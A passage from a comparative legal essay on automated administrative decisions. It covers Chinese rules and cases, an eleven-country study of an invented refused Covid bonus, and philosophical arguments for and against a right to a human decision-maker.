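Article 33 extends the statute to state organs, subject to a few special provisions. Xixin Wang, a law professor at Peking University, infers in *China* (2026) that citizens may refuse a government office's automated decision just as they may refuse a company's, since none of the special provisions mentions automation. Fu agrees that Article 24 binds public bodies, but denies that it authorises them to automate anything. Wang finds neither a general legal basis for automated administration in Chinese law nor a prohibition on it. Zhang would let people refuse only decisions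 above a certain threshold, such as a large fine or an order that closes a business.

The exceptions for the state are wide. An organ need not notify people if notice would hinder its statutory duties, and other laws or regulations can limit the general right to refuse processing. The sanctions for companies and state organs differ even more. A company that seriously breaks the law risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or five per cent of its annual turnover. If a state organ breaks it, a higher organ or the data protection authorities order it to correct the fault and discipline those responsible. People can also sue when an organisation rejects a request to exercise their rights.

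Newer rules add detail without changing this structure. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Data security technology* (2025) is a national standard on automated decisions that use personal information. It took effect in October 2025, but it is a recommended standard and not binding by itself. The State Council's 2025 regulation on sharing government data does not specify when agencies may share personal information with one another, so Zhang argues against reading it as permission to reuse information for a different purpose.

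### Traffic cameras and the duty to check

Most people in China encounter automated penalties through traffic enforcement. Yu Lingyun's *交警非现场执法的规范构建* describes the process. A camera detects a violation, photographs the car and stores the record. The driver can then use a self-service platform or a phone app, which imposes the penalty and takes the payment. Summary procedure covers warnings and fines of up to 200 yuan. Yu points out that the police introduced both steps on their own initiative and that the rules came later.

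Article 41 of the Penalty Law regulates the first step. The authority must check that the cameras meet legal and technical requirements, place them reasonably, mark them clearly and publish their locations. It must also review each record before using it as evidence. The driver must be able to look up the record and defend herself, and the authority may not restrict these rights, even indirectly. The duty to review resembles the one the European Court of Justice imposed for airline passenger data, except that Article 41 does not say that a person must do the review. Fu adds that the article does not address the more basic question of whether software may decide on the penalty at all.

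A reconsideration decision (行政复议决定书) by the Shenzhen Municipal People's Government, no. 7673 of 2024, shows the sequence. On the night of 11 November 2024, a camera recorded a car parked in a yellow grid under a flyover. The traffic police reviewed the record and entered it into their system. Ten days later the owner dealt with the violation in the app, which displayed the notice of the penalty and the driver's rights before the police imposed a fine of 1,000 yuan. The city's regulation allows fines of 200 to 2,000 yuan for illegal parking, and a published benchmark sets the fine at 1,000 yuan for certain places.

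Two other drivers' complaints show what a review of the photograph can and cannot catch. In Guangzhou, a man said that the police had recorded the wrong place and that his dashboard camera proved he had never driven to the tunnel entrance named in the notice, according to the Guangzhou Municipal People's Government's reconsideration decision no. 352 of 2024. A reviewer can settle that by comparing the pictures with a map. In Shanghai, a camera caught a driver from Jiangsu in a tunnel at 7.13 in the morning, thirteen minutes after a daily ban on cars from other provinces had begun. He said that a traffic jam had kept him from leaving in time, according to the Putuo District People's Government's reconsideration decision no. 257 of 2025. The photograph was accurate, but it could not show why he was still in the tunnel, and the Penalty Law excuses people who can prove that they were not at fault.

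Some authorities confine remote enforcement to cases that call for little judgement. The Shanghai urban management bureau's *上海市城市管理领域非现场执法工作规定* (2023) allows it for street trading outside shops, oversized lorries, night-time construction and other frequent violations that are visible and easy to judge.

### Judges who may not hand over the decision

Chinese courts follow a much stricter rule than Chinese agencies. In its opinions on AI in the courts, the Supreme People's Court (2022) stated that AI may not replace a judge's decision, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only for reference, and they must make every ruling themselves and bear responsibility for it. They may also decline to use the tools. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, again told the national legislature that only judges can bear judicial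 responsibility. The court's opinions are guidance, and the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings.

The Chinese rule against machines deciding court cases goes further than any American due process ruling or German dignity ruling, because it would hold even if a machine decided cases more accurately than any judge. The rule is based on responsibility, as was the French senators' argument in the 1970s. This also explains why the same legal system can readily allow automated fines. In Chinese courts, the judge who decides a case is responsible for the decision, but in the administration the organ is responsible, and an organ can take responsibility for a program.

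The opinions also encourage courts to use AI throughout a case. In Shenzhen, a system used since 2023 helps with filing, reviewing documents, hearings and drafting, and has cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes, according to China Daily (2025). *Smart courts, smart justice*, a dissertation on the reforms from 2013 to 2022, traces them to a conviction that automation will make the administration of justice scientific and therefore fairer.

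The opinions call for tools that recommend similar cases, make rulings more uniform and warn when a judgment deviates from the usual range. A judge may ignore such a warning, but if court leaders see it too, it is safer for her to stay within that range. The warnings therefore reduce how much a judge is likely to contribute to a judgment, even though the rule ensures that a person signs it.

### Do people sue?

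Wang writes that no citizen in China has ever sued the government over automated administrative decision-making. Fu's footnotes contradict this, citing about a dozen rulings from 2015 to 2023 in disputes over automated systems, most of them about traffic. In Zhuhai, a driver who had not moved his car after an accident faced a fine of between 200 and 500 yuan, but the police platform set it at 500 for everybody. The court held the fine unlawful because the police had not considered all the relevant factors. In Chengdu, a driver used a self-service machine because the queue at the counter was long, then challenged the photographs and complained that the machine had deprived him of his right to be heard.

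Wang may have meant something narrower, such as a lawsuit that relies on the right to refuse in Article 24. That right took effect only in November 2021, after nearly all of Fu's cases. Even this narrower claim is hard to check, because Chinese courts now publish few administrative judgments. Of more than 670,000 in 2022, only 854, or about one in 800, appeared online, according to figures by the Tsinghua law professor He Haibo in Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments*.

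People do sue, but in the rulings Fu collects, the courts usually examine the technology very little. In a case about cameras that use sonar to locate honking cars, Shanghai's high court checked only whether the police had followed the procedure and whether the system plainly contradicted logic or science. In a Shenzhen case, software had marked a car as due for scrapping, and the authority cancelled its number plates without telling the owner. The court called this a minor procedural violation and let the cancellation stand. A Xi'an court held in 2023 that a driver who paid through the app had accepted the facts, and counted this against the driver. Fu criticises the courts for treating consent to use an app as enough to let software decide. In Fu's view, an automated decision taken without the required informed consent should be void.

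The Supreme People's Court issued its first general document on AI disputes in September 2026. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) lists the document's main topics as deepfakes, the use of AI to obtain personal information, algorithmic price discrimination and self-driving car accidents. These are mostly disputes between private parties, so the document is unlikely to help someone in a dispute with a government office.

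### The red codes in Henan

The best-known abuse of an automated system in China never became a lawsuit, according to Wang. During the pandemic, health codes on people's phones showed green, yellow or red according to their risk of infection. The codes were voluntary in name, but people needed one to travel, work or see a doctor. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings in a banking scandal were preparing to protest in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, when their codes turned red and they could no longer move around freely. The city's disciplinary authorities counted 1,317 people affected and punished five officials, whom Wang regards as low-ranking. Wang thinks the affair left the impression that the Personal Information Protection Law was more or less powerless against the state.

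The Henan health-code case tests the claim that automation curbs favouritism and abuse. The software had rules for assigning colours, but officials overrode them. If codes could have been changed only after a positive test or a recorded exposure, the depositors would have kept their green codes. Automation can therefore bind officials, but only if somebody outside their control decides who may alter the output. Otherwise officials can use it to do what they already wanted to do, but faster. The depositors received no notice or reasons and had no practical way to refuse.

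Fu's argument about responsibility also looks weaker after Henan. It relies on the organ answering to the legislature and the courts, but there the organ's own superiors disciplined a few people after a public outcry. Defenders of the Chinese system can reply that this is how it is meant to work. Luo (2025), in *Internalizing Public Disputes*, describes how the government has made administrative reconsideration the preferred channel for disputes between citizens and agencies, a preference that a 2023 statute put into law. Reconsideration is more flexible than litigation, and the reviewing body can examine whether a decision was reasonable as well as lawful. Since January 2024, people have generally had to seek reconsideration before suing over a penalty that an officer imposed by summary procedure, as with most small traffic fines.

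The reply is a good one for routine mistakes. The Guangzhou driver needed someone with access to the police records to look at two photographs, and a city office can do that sooner and more cheaply than a judge. The office might also have looked more closely, since courts defer heavily to the technology. However, Luo reports that bureaucratic resistance limits what reconsideration achieves, even as the number of cases rises.

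The reply fails when the higher authority wanted the result or prefers not to know about it. A court is useful in such cases only if it is independent of that authority, and Chinese courts often have not been. Ma, Cheng and He (2022) explain in *From Local to Upper Capture* that local governments have long controlled the courts' money and staff. Reforms since 2014 have tried to reduce this control. SCCEI's *The Rise of China's Judiciary and Its Limits* lists several, including central provincial budgets for local courts and a duty to accept all administrative claims. The Supreme People's Court also let railway courts, which local governments do not run, hear administrative cases.

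Courts concluded 2.83 million administrative cases at first instance between May 2015 and June 2025, according to China Daily's *Law reinforces supervision of administrative acts* (2025). One dispute concerned a road where cameras caught a very large number of vehicles in less than two years. He Haibo agreed with the ruling. He pointed out that the law lets courts revoke official acts that are "clearly inappropriate", and he thinks this covers acts that cause the public major inconvenience. The intermediate court also sent recommendations to the traffic authorities, who then improved all the signs in the area. An official who checked each photograph would have found that almost every driver had broken the rule, but might never have asked why so many did.

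## One refused application under five legal systems

Lawyers in Europe, the United States and China argue from different premises, but a refused applicant mostly wants to know what went wrong and how to get her money. For a 2026 study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, scholars from eleven legal systems compared how their systems handle these practical questions by analysing the same invented refusal. Mrs Ratatouille, a restaurant owner who has lost a lot of income in the Covid pandemic, applies online for a €5,000 bonus. She believes she meets every requirement and fills in all the fields, but the platform blocks the application and tells her she is not eligible, without naming the requirement she failed. She cannot correct the form or send another. When she asks the responsible office, it replies that the block amounts to a formal refusal.

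She is worse off than the warehouse worker, who at least learned that the software had put her income above a limit.

### How the study worked

Ferrari Zumbini, who led the study, took its method from a project on European private law that began in 1993. Researchers give each national expert a set of facts instead of a legal concept, and ask how the expert's own legal system would decide the case, based on its statutes, rulings, scholarship and official practice. This avoids a common problem in comparative law, where two countries use the same word for different things.

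*Questionnaire*, by Ferrari Zumbini, Conticelli and Parona, contains general questions, such as whether a national act defines automated administrative decisions, and seven invented cases. The experts met in Rome in April 2024, replaced one case, added another and revised the rest until each could happen in all eleven systems. The bonus case, which came out of that meeting, reproduces the main events of a real case described by the Dutch expert, according to Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*. In a very similar dispute, a man applying for Covid support got stuck on a screen telling him that his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that a screenshot was not a decision he could contest, but in 2022 the District Court of Amsterdam held that it was.

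In *Case 1*, Zußner and Wang (2026) answered for Austria and China, and other experts answered for Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU itself. They wrote in late 2024. Only the Italian and American reports were updated in October 2025, so the British answer predates the UK's new rules on automated decisions.

| | May software refuse her alone? | What the office owed her | Who reviews | What she can win |
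|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, if a legal provision permits it and the criteria need no judgement | Reasons, but no hearing | In some states the authority first, then an administrative court | The bonus itself |
| France | Yes, with disclosure | A statement that an algorithm decided, and details on request | An administrative court | Annulment |
| Italy | Yes under the 2019 rulings, less clearly since a 2025 law | A rule she can understand, and an official's involvement | An administrative court | Annulment |
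| United States | No general rule against it | Probably notice of the grounds | A federal court, if she has standing | A ruling that sets the refusal aside |
| China | No general rule for or against it | An explanation on request | A government body or a court | Uncertain |

### Germany and the power to award the bonus

A German court would first ask whether the words on the screen were an administrative act, a binding official decision that a person can challenge. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, who answered for Germany, conclude that "You are not eligible for the bonus" was binding rather than mere information, because the office treated the matter as closed. They also point out that Mrs Ratatouille has not yet appealed, since she only asked for an explanation and German law requires her to show that she contests the result.

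Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act determines whether software could refuse her application. An authority may issue a fully automated act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, which is room to judge whether an uncertain legal term fits the facts. German legislators set this limit because they did not trust software to weigh competing factors or interpret ambiguous terms. If the bonus depends on hard facts, such as whether turnover fell by a certain amount, the decision can be automated if the scheme's rules allow it. The section applies whether or not an act involves personal data, so a company that owned the restaurant could also rely on it, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects only human beings.

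German courts would probably reject Mrs Ratatouille's claim to a hearing. German authorities must hear people before encroaching on their rights, and most scholars think that refusing an application is an encroachment. The courts disagree, because an applicant does not yet have a right that the refusal could take away. American judges draw nearly the same distinction between people who lose a benefit and people who have yet to receive one. The distinction is odd in Germany, where Europe's object formula originated.

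Her complaint about the missing reasons would succeed, but it might not help her much. The Act lets an authority omit reasons for some automated decisions, but lawyers read this exception as covering only cases in which the reasons are obvious, and nobody could guess the reason from her screen. The authority can still repair the defect by giving its reasons during the appeal or even in court. The court then checks for itself whether she qualifies for the bonus, and grants it if she does. Otherwise it upholds the refusal despite the faulty procedure.

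### France and Italy

French law lets authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone if they meet disclosure requirements. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, the purpose of the processing, and how the person can obtain the algorithm's rules, if necessary with the help of CADA, the commission on access to official documents. If Mrs Ratatouille asks, the authority must tell her in intelligible form how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, how it weighted them in her case, and what operations it performed. Authorities with more than fifty staff must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online.

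In France, a decision without the required statement has been void since July 2020. Mrs Ratatouille would therefore win there, as Lanna concludes, without having to prove that she qualified. The French court would annul the refusal even if the software had reached the right result, whereas a German court would overlook the defect in that case. Annulment would not get her the money, though, because the office could presumably run the same program again and issue a valid refusal that includes the statement.

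In Italy the judges acted first. A regional court in Rome had held that a computerised procedure was incompatible with the legal framework, but the Council of State rejected that view in 2019 in the litigation over teachers' postings. It thought that authorities should normally be encouraged to let computers sort large numbers of applications by rules set in advance, but it treated the program's formula as a legal rule written in mathematics. The formula must be reasonable and proportionate like any other rule, the authority must translate it into the legal rule behind it, and courts can review everything from the program's design to the data entered. The judges also drew on Article 22 for a principle of non-exclusivity, under which a person can insist on an official's involvement unless one of that article's exceptions applies. D'Ancona thinks the platform breached this principle by refusing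 a second application.

According to Ferrari Zumbini in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a German authority could still supply reasons in court, but in Italy they would come too late.

Some Italian lawyers think the Council of State went too far. Galetta and Pinotti (2023) argue that the statute telling authorities to use automated tools covers the steps of a procedure but not the final decision. Parliament moved towards their view in September 2025 with Law 132, which allows AI only to support an official, who remains solely responsible for the decision. Ferrari Zumbini reads the law as effectively excluding fully automated acts. That reading may be too broad, because the law takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, as Galetta and D'Ancona note in *Italy*. A program that only compares a restaurant's losses with a fixed threshold arguably doesn't infer anything,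 as that definition requires, so it may not count as AI.

### The American threshold

The American experts, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, note that Covid programmes in the United States used AI to look for fraud, not to decide who was eligible. If an agency did use software to refuse Mrs Ratatouille, she could claim notice of the refusal and its grounds, although *Goldberg v. Kelly* concerned people already receiving benefits. The government might reply that an agency need only report its use of AI to government auditors, an argument that has not been tested in court.

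The office's blunt answer would help her, because federal courts generally review only final agency action. She could then ask a judge to set the refusal aside as arbitrary, and an agency would struggle to defend a refusal it had not explained.

Before that, she would have to show an injury that gives her standing to sue. In 2021 a federal court in Wisconsin dismissed the case of a man who blamed a computer error at the US tax agency, the IRS, for the loss of his Covid stimulus payment. He said the agency's failure to fix the error showed indifference to his disability. The court held that missing the payment was not a sufficient injury, and never considered whether the agency had acted lawfully. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman suspect that the ruling may depend on peculiarities of tax law. It looks like an outlier, since lost money is usually the easiest injury to prove. In a New Jersey case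 the same year, misreported student loans had lowered a woman's credit score by 97 points. She had standing because she had lost a home as a result, though the court ruled against her on other grounds.

### The Chinese routes

Wang gives Mrs Ratatouille more options than almost anyone else in the study. She can ask for administrative reconsideration or go to court, and argue in either place that the refusal was unlawful, opaque and unfair. She can demand an explanation under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. She can also request the detailed criteria and the reasons for her disqualification under the regulations on open government information. This last option looks the most practical because it needs no lawsuit and no argument about algorithms.

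Wang lists the arguments open to Mrs Ratatouille but says little about how her case would end. Elsewhere in the study, Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, calls the same rights purely theoretical and repeats Wang's claim that nobody has sued. Fu's traffic rulings contradict that claim. The judges in those rulings took little interest in the technology, so a reviewer would be more likely to ask whether Mrs Ratatouille met the published criteria than how the platform had applied them. That review might be enough for a bonus with fixed criteria.

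### When the bonus calls for judgement

Suppose the government reserves the bonus for restaurants that matter to their neighbourhood. In Germany, section 35a would then rule out full automation, so the court would quash the refusal. But if the authority still had a choice to make, the court could not award Mrs Ratatouille her €5,000. It would order a human official to decide again without the algorithm.

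In the United States the same change weakens her position, because the due process clauses do not protect a benefit that officials are free to refuse.

In Britain, no general statute forbids a public body to automate a discretionary decision, but a body with discretion may not bind itself to a rigid rule. Software that applied the same fixed weights to every restaurant could therefore be unlawful. Chinese law has no general prohibition either, though most scholars there would want the legislature to authorise such a system first.

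Italy's Law 132 would let AI propose an answer but require that an official be free to reject it. Italian courts have been less strict about formulas. The culture ministry uses complicated calculations to divide its funding for the performing arts, and in 2016 the Council of State accepted this method as a technical judgement that courts review only to a limited extent. Courts might give similarly limited review to a formula that scored a restaurant's importance to its neighbourhood.

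When software decides, an official or a programmer has already exercised judgement by choosing how much neighbourhood importance counts against lost income, and the program applies that choice to everyone. Ferrari Zumbini fears that programmers will settle political questions this way without public debate. In another of the study's cases, a town hires a company to optimise its bus routes. Moving a stop by 900 metres may improve the network but make life harder for the people who used that stop. She suggests that the company submit several plans with different weightings and let the authority choose, which seems a better safeguard than asking an official to approve a single finished plan.

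Estonian law sets out sector by sector where automation is allowed, and a reform of the administrative procedure act is under way to add general rules. The authority is responsible for the parameters it feeds into a system, and a human must step in when the system cannot protect values such as privacy, security or the correctness of the decision. Ferrari Zumbini compares this intervention to an emergency brake, but it works only if someone notices in time that it is needed.

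In 2022, people backed by an NGO challenged a series of logging permits in the Estonian courts. They claimed that AI had made the decisions, which Estonian law forbids where officials have discretion. The forestry authority had in fact used ordinary electronic tools that left its staff free to decide. The Tallinn Administrative Court added that an authority remains responsible for a decision even if a computer program or AI proposes it.

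Nyman-Metcalf doubts that Mrs Ratatouille's case could arise in Estonia, because public services there must let people resume an interrupted application or start again, and a provider that fails to may be liable. Estonia also links its public databases through X-Road, which records every access. A benefits office with such links could have looked up the warehouse worker's pay for the whole year instead of multiplying one month's pay by twelve.

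### When a learned model decides

The questionnaire also asked whether it would matter if the platform used machine learning. Most of the experts thought it would not. Anthony, for the United Kingdom, argues that a public decision is either lawful or not, whatever produced it. The German, American and Chinese answers are similar.

They are right about the duty, but an authority also has to be able to perform it, and a learned model may not contain a requirement that Mrs Ratatouille failed. Parona, who adapted the case to a bonus paid by EU institutions, is one of the few to say that the remedy depends on this. He argues that the Court of Justice could reconstruct the mistake and possibly order the award if the criteria were fixed, but would have much less information to work from with a learned model.

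Lanna sets out the clearest limit, for France: an authority must control its system, and any changes in it, well enough to explain in detail what happened in a person's case, so it may use an unexplainable model only to support a human. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer see little point in using a learned model in Germany, because section 35a lets software decide only cases that simple if-then rules can already handle. Italian and Dutch courts have so far developed their tests in cases about rule-based systems. D'Ancona regards the opacity of learned models as an unsolved problem, more technological than legal.

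The study's second case involves a stronger dispute about secrecy. A woman applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program considers factors including population density, traffic and her personal circumstances, and gives a negative opinion. The local authority refuses her, citing only that opinion and the public interest, and will not disclose the program. Conticelli reports that Italian law ranks transparency above commercial confidentiality. In the United States the developer's interests generally prevail, with narrow exceptions. A Chinese court would weigh the public interest against trade secrets, and state secrets might also be an issue, even if the government had written the program itself. The Austrian expert thinks the applicant needs proper reasons but perhaps not the source code.

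A real dispute of this kind in Spain concerned BOSCO, a program that decides who is eligible for a welfare subsidy known as the social bonus. In September 2025 the Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, the right to see the program's source code.

### A common core, and what it leaves open

Ferrari Zumbini concludes that a common core of safeguards is emerging in all eleven systems. People should have access to information, a chance to take part, reasons they can understand and a way to contest the result. She adds two newer requirements, human oversight and traceability (keeping records that let someone reconstruct how a system reached its output). The evidence is strongest on contestation, since every expert thought Mrs Ratatouille could challenge the refusal somewhere and none thought the use of an algorithm would prevent review. The Amsterdam authority's argument about the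 screenshot shows that officials do not always assume such decisions are open to challenge.

The agreement among the eleven systems is less impressive than it looks, because they did not reach it independently. Seven are EU member states, one is the EU itself, and the United Kingdom had kept the GDPR when its expert wrote, so nine of the eleven were working with some version of Article 22.

The core also gives less protection when someone needs to rely on it. Ferrari Zumbini counts Germany among the systems that insist on a prior hearing, but under the German answer Mrs Ratatouille does not get one. Conticelli reports that a German court would find the refusal unlawful because no human took part in a decision that required some discretion, whereas Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer assumed fixed criteria and found automation permissible. Human oversight is also supposed to be part of the core,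 but Ferrari Zumbini reports that the Trump administration cut it back in 2025 in the name of efficiency, within a year of the Biden administration's rules. In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis (2026) finds a general trend towards human oversight and fuller reasons in cases about restrictive measures, but wide differences over transparency, access to source code and training data, and whether groups can sue.

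A larger limitation is that the experts mostly describe what the law provides and do not measure how many refused applicants complain, how long they wait or how many get paid. Ferrari Zumbini makes this point forcefully about China, where officials in Henan turned people's health codes red despite their legal rights. It also applies in Europe. The childcare benefit scandal happened in the Netherlands, although the Dutch experts describe fairly stringent judicial review of algorithms there. German authorities still make very little use of full automation, so there has been little chance to see how well section 35a works.

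Two legal systems may impose the same duty on different grounds. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer justify the duty to give reasons instrumentally, explaining that Mrs Ratatouille needs them to check for a mistake or change her situation to fit the requirements. Italy's Council of State derives much the same duty from the citizen's right of defence, and regards the need to know how an authority used its power as inalienable.

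The reasons for requiring human involvement vary even more. Austria's Constitutional Court accepts automated decisions only under a specific law that makes the competent authority accountable for them, because the constitution places the administration under the direction of its highest organs, which bear responsibility for it. A more accurate program would not affect that requirement. Germany's section 35a rests on the legislators' doubt that software could weigh competing factors reliably, so Germany would lose its stated reason for the rule if software came to do this better than officials.

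## Whether a correct machine decision can still wrong a person

Would any objection to software remain if it decided as well as the best officials? Suppose the housing office replaces its crude form with a system that looks up the warehouse worker's pay for the whole year. The system correctly refuses her claim because she earned too much, and a careful official would have done the same. She has lost no money she was entitled to, so any complaint must be about how the office treated her.

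### The value of being heard

Jerry Mashaw, the Yale law professor who accused the Supreme Court of neglecting questions of value in *Mathews*, tried to identify those values in a 1981 article that worked towards a dignitary theory of due process. The theory starts from the everyday distinction between losing and being treated unfairly. Mashaw argued that people need to explain and justify what they have done, and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth" (quoted in *A Right to a Human Decision*). On this theory, the office wrongs the warehouse worker if it never lets her speak, even when its refusal is correct. She might have wanted to explain that she took the overtime to clear a debt, though the rules make her reasons irrelevant.

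Mashaw's theory is partly a claim about psychology, and *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews psychologists' research on it. People often consider a procedure fair because they had a say, even when their opinion had little influence on the result, since being allowed to speak acknowledges them as members of the community. But they must also feel that someone listened. Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones found in 2002 that speaking made people rate a procedure as less fair if they thought their words could not affect the outcome. This fits Redish and Marshall's example of the official who has already made up his mind.

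Other defenders of hearings appeal to participation and respect rather than feelings. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because it lets the affected person take part by presenting proofs and arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, thinks this shows respect because the law then treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own" on how a rule applies to them. Fuller's account implies that a machine unable to respond to reasons could not adjudicate at all.

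How far this excludes machines depends on what they can do. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 test in which a few ungrammatical distractors cut the accuracy of some reading programs from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent. Today's language models are far better readers. One could read the warehouse worker's letter, ask her a question about it and change the result if her answer mattered. That would seem to satisfy Fuller, but it might not satisfy Waldron, who could reply that a system can process her view without respecting it. His reply would depend on the further premise that only a being capable of understanding her can show her respect. The European argument from recognition depends on the same premise.

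### A judge who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a reason to keep human judges that does not depend on humans catching errors that machines miss, an argument they expect to "wear thin as technology evolves". Their principle of role-reversibility, which Pasquale took from them, is that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. On their account, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be on trial herself, and this knowledge makes the verdict an act of self-rule. They do not claim that the jury arose for this reason, but they think it is among the best reasons for keeping it.

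A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. On this view, however much AI improves, a correct sentence from a machine would still wrong the defendant, because the court would have subjected him to judgment by something that does not itself risk being judged.

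If reversibility were strictly necessary, many human decisions that lawyers accept would also be illegitimate, a result its defenders probably don't want. An immigration officer who refuses a visa is usually a citizen and cannot be deported, and an adult judge in a juvenile court will never be a juvenile defendant. Defenders could answer that these officials can at least imagine the other role, but imagining a role is much weaker than being liable to occupy it.

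Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, raises a different objection: role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and a state with AI judges might reach those ends by other means. One could imagine requiring the ministers who approve the housing software, and the engineers who build it, to have their own claims decided by it, which would give them the same reason to be careful as a juror. This reply works well if reversibility is meant to restrain the powerful, but less well if it is meant to ensure that a fellow citizen looks at the particular case and accepts responsibility for the result, which is closer to what the French senators and the Supreme People's Court wanted of judges.

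### Huq's four grounds

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks no argument of this kind justifies a general right to a human decision. People choose a learned model's training data and target, so every machine decision already involves human choices. Huq reasons that the right must therefore require a person to step in after the machine has classified someone, and he asks why that moment matters. His argument covers decisions that authorities make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, such as those about benefits and bail, but not most trials.

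One possible ground is accuracy across the whole population. American law entitles people to a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low, but not to a correct result. Huq expects machines to make fewer mistakes than most officials on tasks that both can perform. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20 to 10 per cent. He regards it as a serious problem if a model's errors fall mainly on one racial group, but returning to human judges could leave the same imbalance and produce more errors.

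A second ground is the interest of the person judged, who may want to take part or to give reasons. Huq answers the argument from taking part by arguing that meeting a human decider can itself be degrading. A powerful stranger goes through the claimant's failings, perhaps in public, and may take a dislike to her. He points to users of Woebot, an automated therapist, who find it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged", and he suspects that welfare claimants might feel the same. He also argues that the hope for mercy cannot support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. That is a fair answer to a prisoner who demands leniency, though Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could say that he is still entitled to a judge who is capable of mercy.

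Catherine Taylor's case is a good example for the argument from giving reasons. Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but denies that it justifies human review for everyone. Reviewers would also overturn correct refusals, since persuasive people with bad claims appeal too. Differences between federal judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court gave them more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005. If the model lacks a fact that matters, Huq would rather add it to the model, which would help everyone in Taylor's position.

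Huq's third ground is that the state should act on reasons and treat people as individuals. He replies that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, that a machine's designers settle its reasons in advance, and that human judgement also relies on generalisations. The fourth ground is automation's wider effects on society. Software lets the state use its power with fewer resources, concentrates that power in organisations that have data, and may stop the law from developing through new cases. Huq shares some of these worries but doubts that an individual right is the remedy, because individuals decide separately whether to use it.

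His replies are strongest on the first and fourth grounds. On the third, he passes quickly over his best example of a correct decision that wrongs someone, adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both are right, but if the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed and the owner would still have believed it was blue.

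Suppose an agency finds a woman guilty of benefit fraud because nine in ten people of her age, address and family size commit it. The finding is correct, but the agency would have reached it even if she had been honest. Huq grants that such findings do not deter fraud, but says deterrence is the state's interest, not hers. She still has an objection of her own, because the agency blamed her on evidence unrelated to what she did. But a human official who relied on the same statistic would wrong her in the same way, while software that checked her payslips would not. The example shows that a correct decision can still wrong a person, but it gives her no claim to a human decider.

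On the second ground, Huq admits that he may not have a complete response to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because they take part in its procedures as responsible equals. Huq says he is not persuaded that a legitimate state must involve each person in its deliberations, but he offers no competing theory of legitimacy. Error rates could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what a state owes the people it governs.

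### What a well-calibrated machine requires

Huq proposes that people have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a human one. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, but he leaves the details for later work. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, to mean that about 70 in 100 of the people a model rates at a 70 per cent risk have the predicted outcome, and likewise for other ratings. Auditors could enforce Huq's right by inspecting the code and testing how the tool behaves in use.

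The original warehouse worker, whose form multiplied one month's pay by twelve, has a good claim under this right. The flaw affects everyone with irregular hours, so a court that ordered the office to correct it would also help people who had never complained. But she would first have to discover the flaw, which is hard when she sees only her own refusal. The Houston teachers' expert could not reproduce their scores even with special access. The reference to industry standards is also a weakness, since Huq himself says that many of the tools governments now use are highly flawed.

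The right does not help someone whom a good system refuses by mistake. Huq accepts this and compares it to criminal trials, where the standard of proof allows some wrongful convictions. A convicted defendant can usually appeal, however, which weakens the comparison.

Huq would also not use machine learning where officials lack good historical data or cannot define what they want to predict, or where a decision has an ethical component. He bases these limits on what the technology could do in 2020, when he saw no prospect of machines making ethical decisions, so the limits will move as the technology improves. Someone who accepts all his arguments should be ready to hand over decisions he reserved for people once a machine makes them well. His position is close to that of Fu Chuangyu, who would judge a program by whether it performs an official's duties as well as the official does.

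### Failed on its own aims

Huq asks whether anyone could justify the right to a human decision. Adams-Prassl makes a different objection, that the right has failed at every purpose people have given for it. If that is true, even a convinced defender of dignity should want something else, because the right does not deliver what she values.

He would replace a general right to a human in the loop with people who act before, after and above it, presumably those who help design a system, hear challenges to its results, and supervise it as a whole. The warehouse worker would probably gain from all three. But the recognition argument requires someone to consider her before the office decides, and neither an engineer who never heard of her nor a supervisor who reads statistics does that. The person who hears her challenge comes close, but considers her only after the decision, and only if she challenges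 it.

### Listening without deciding

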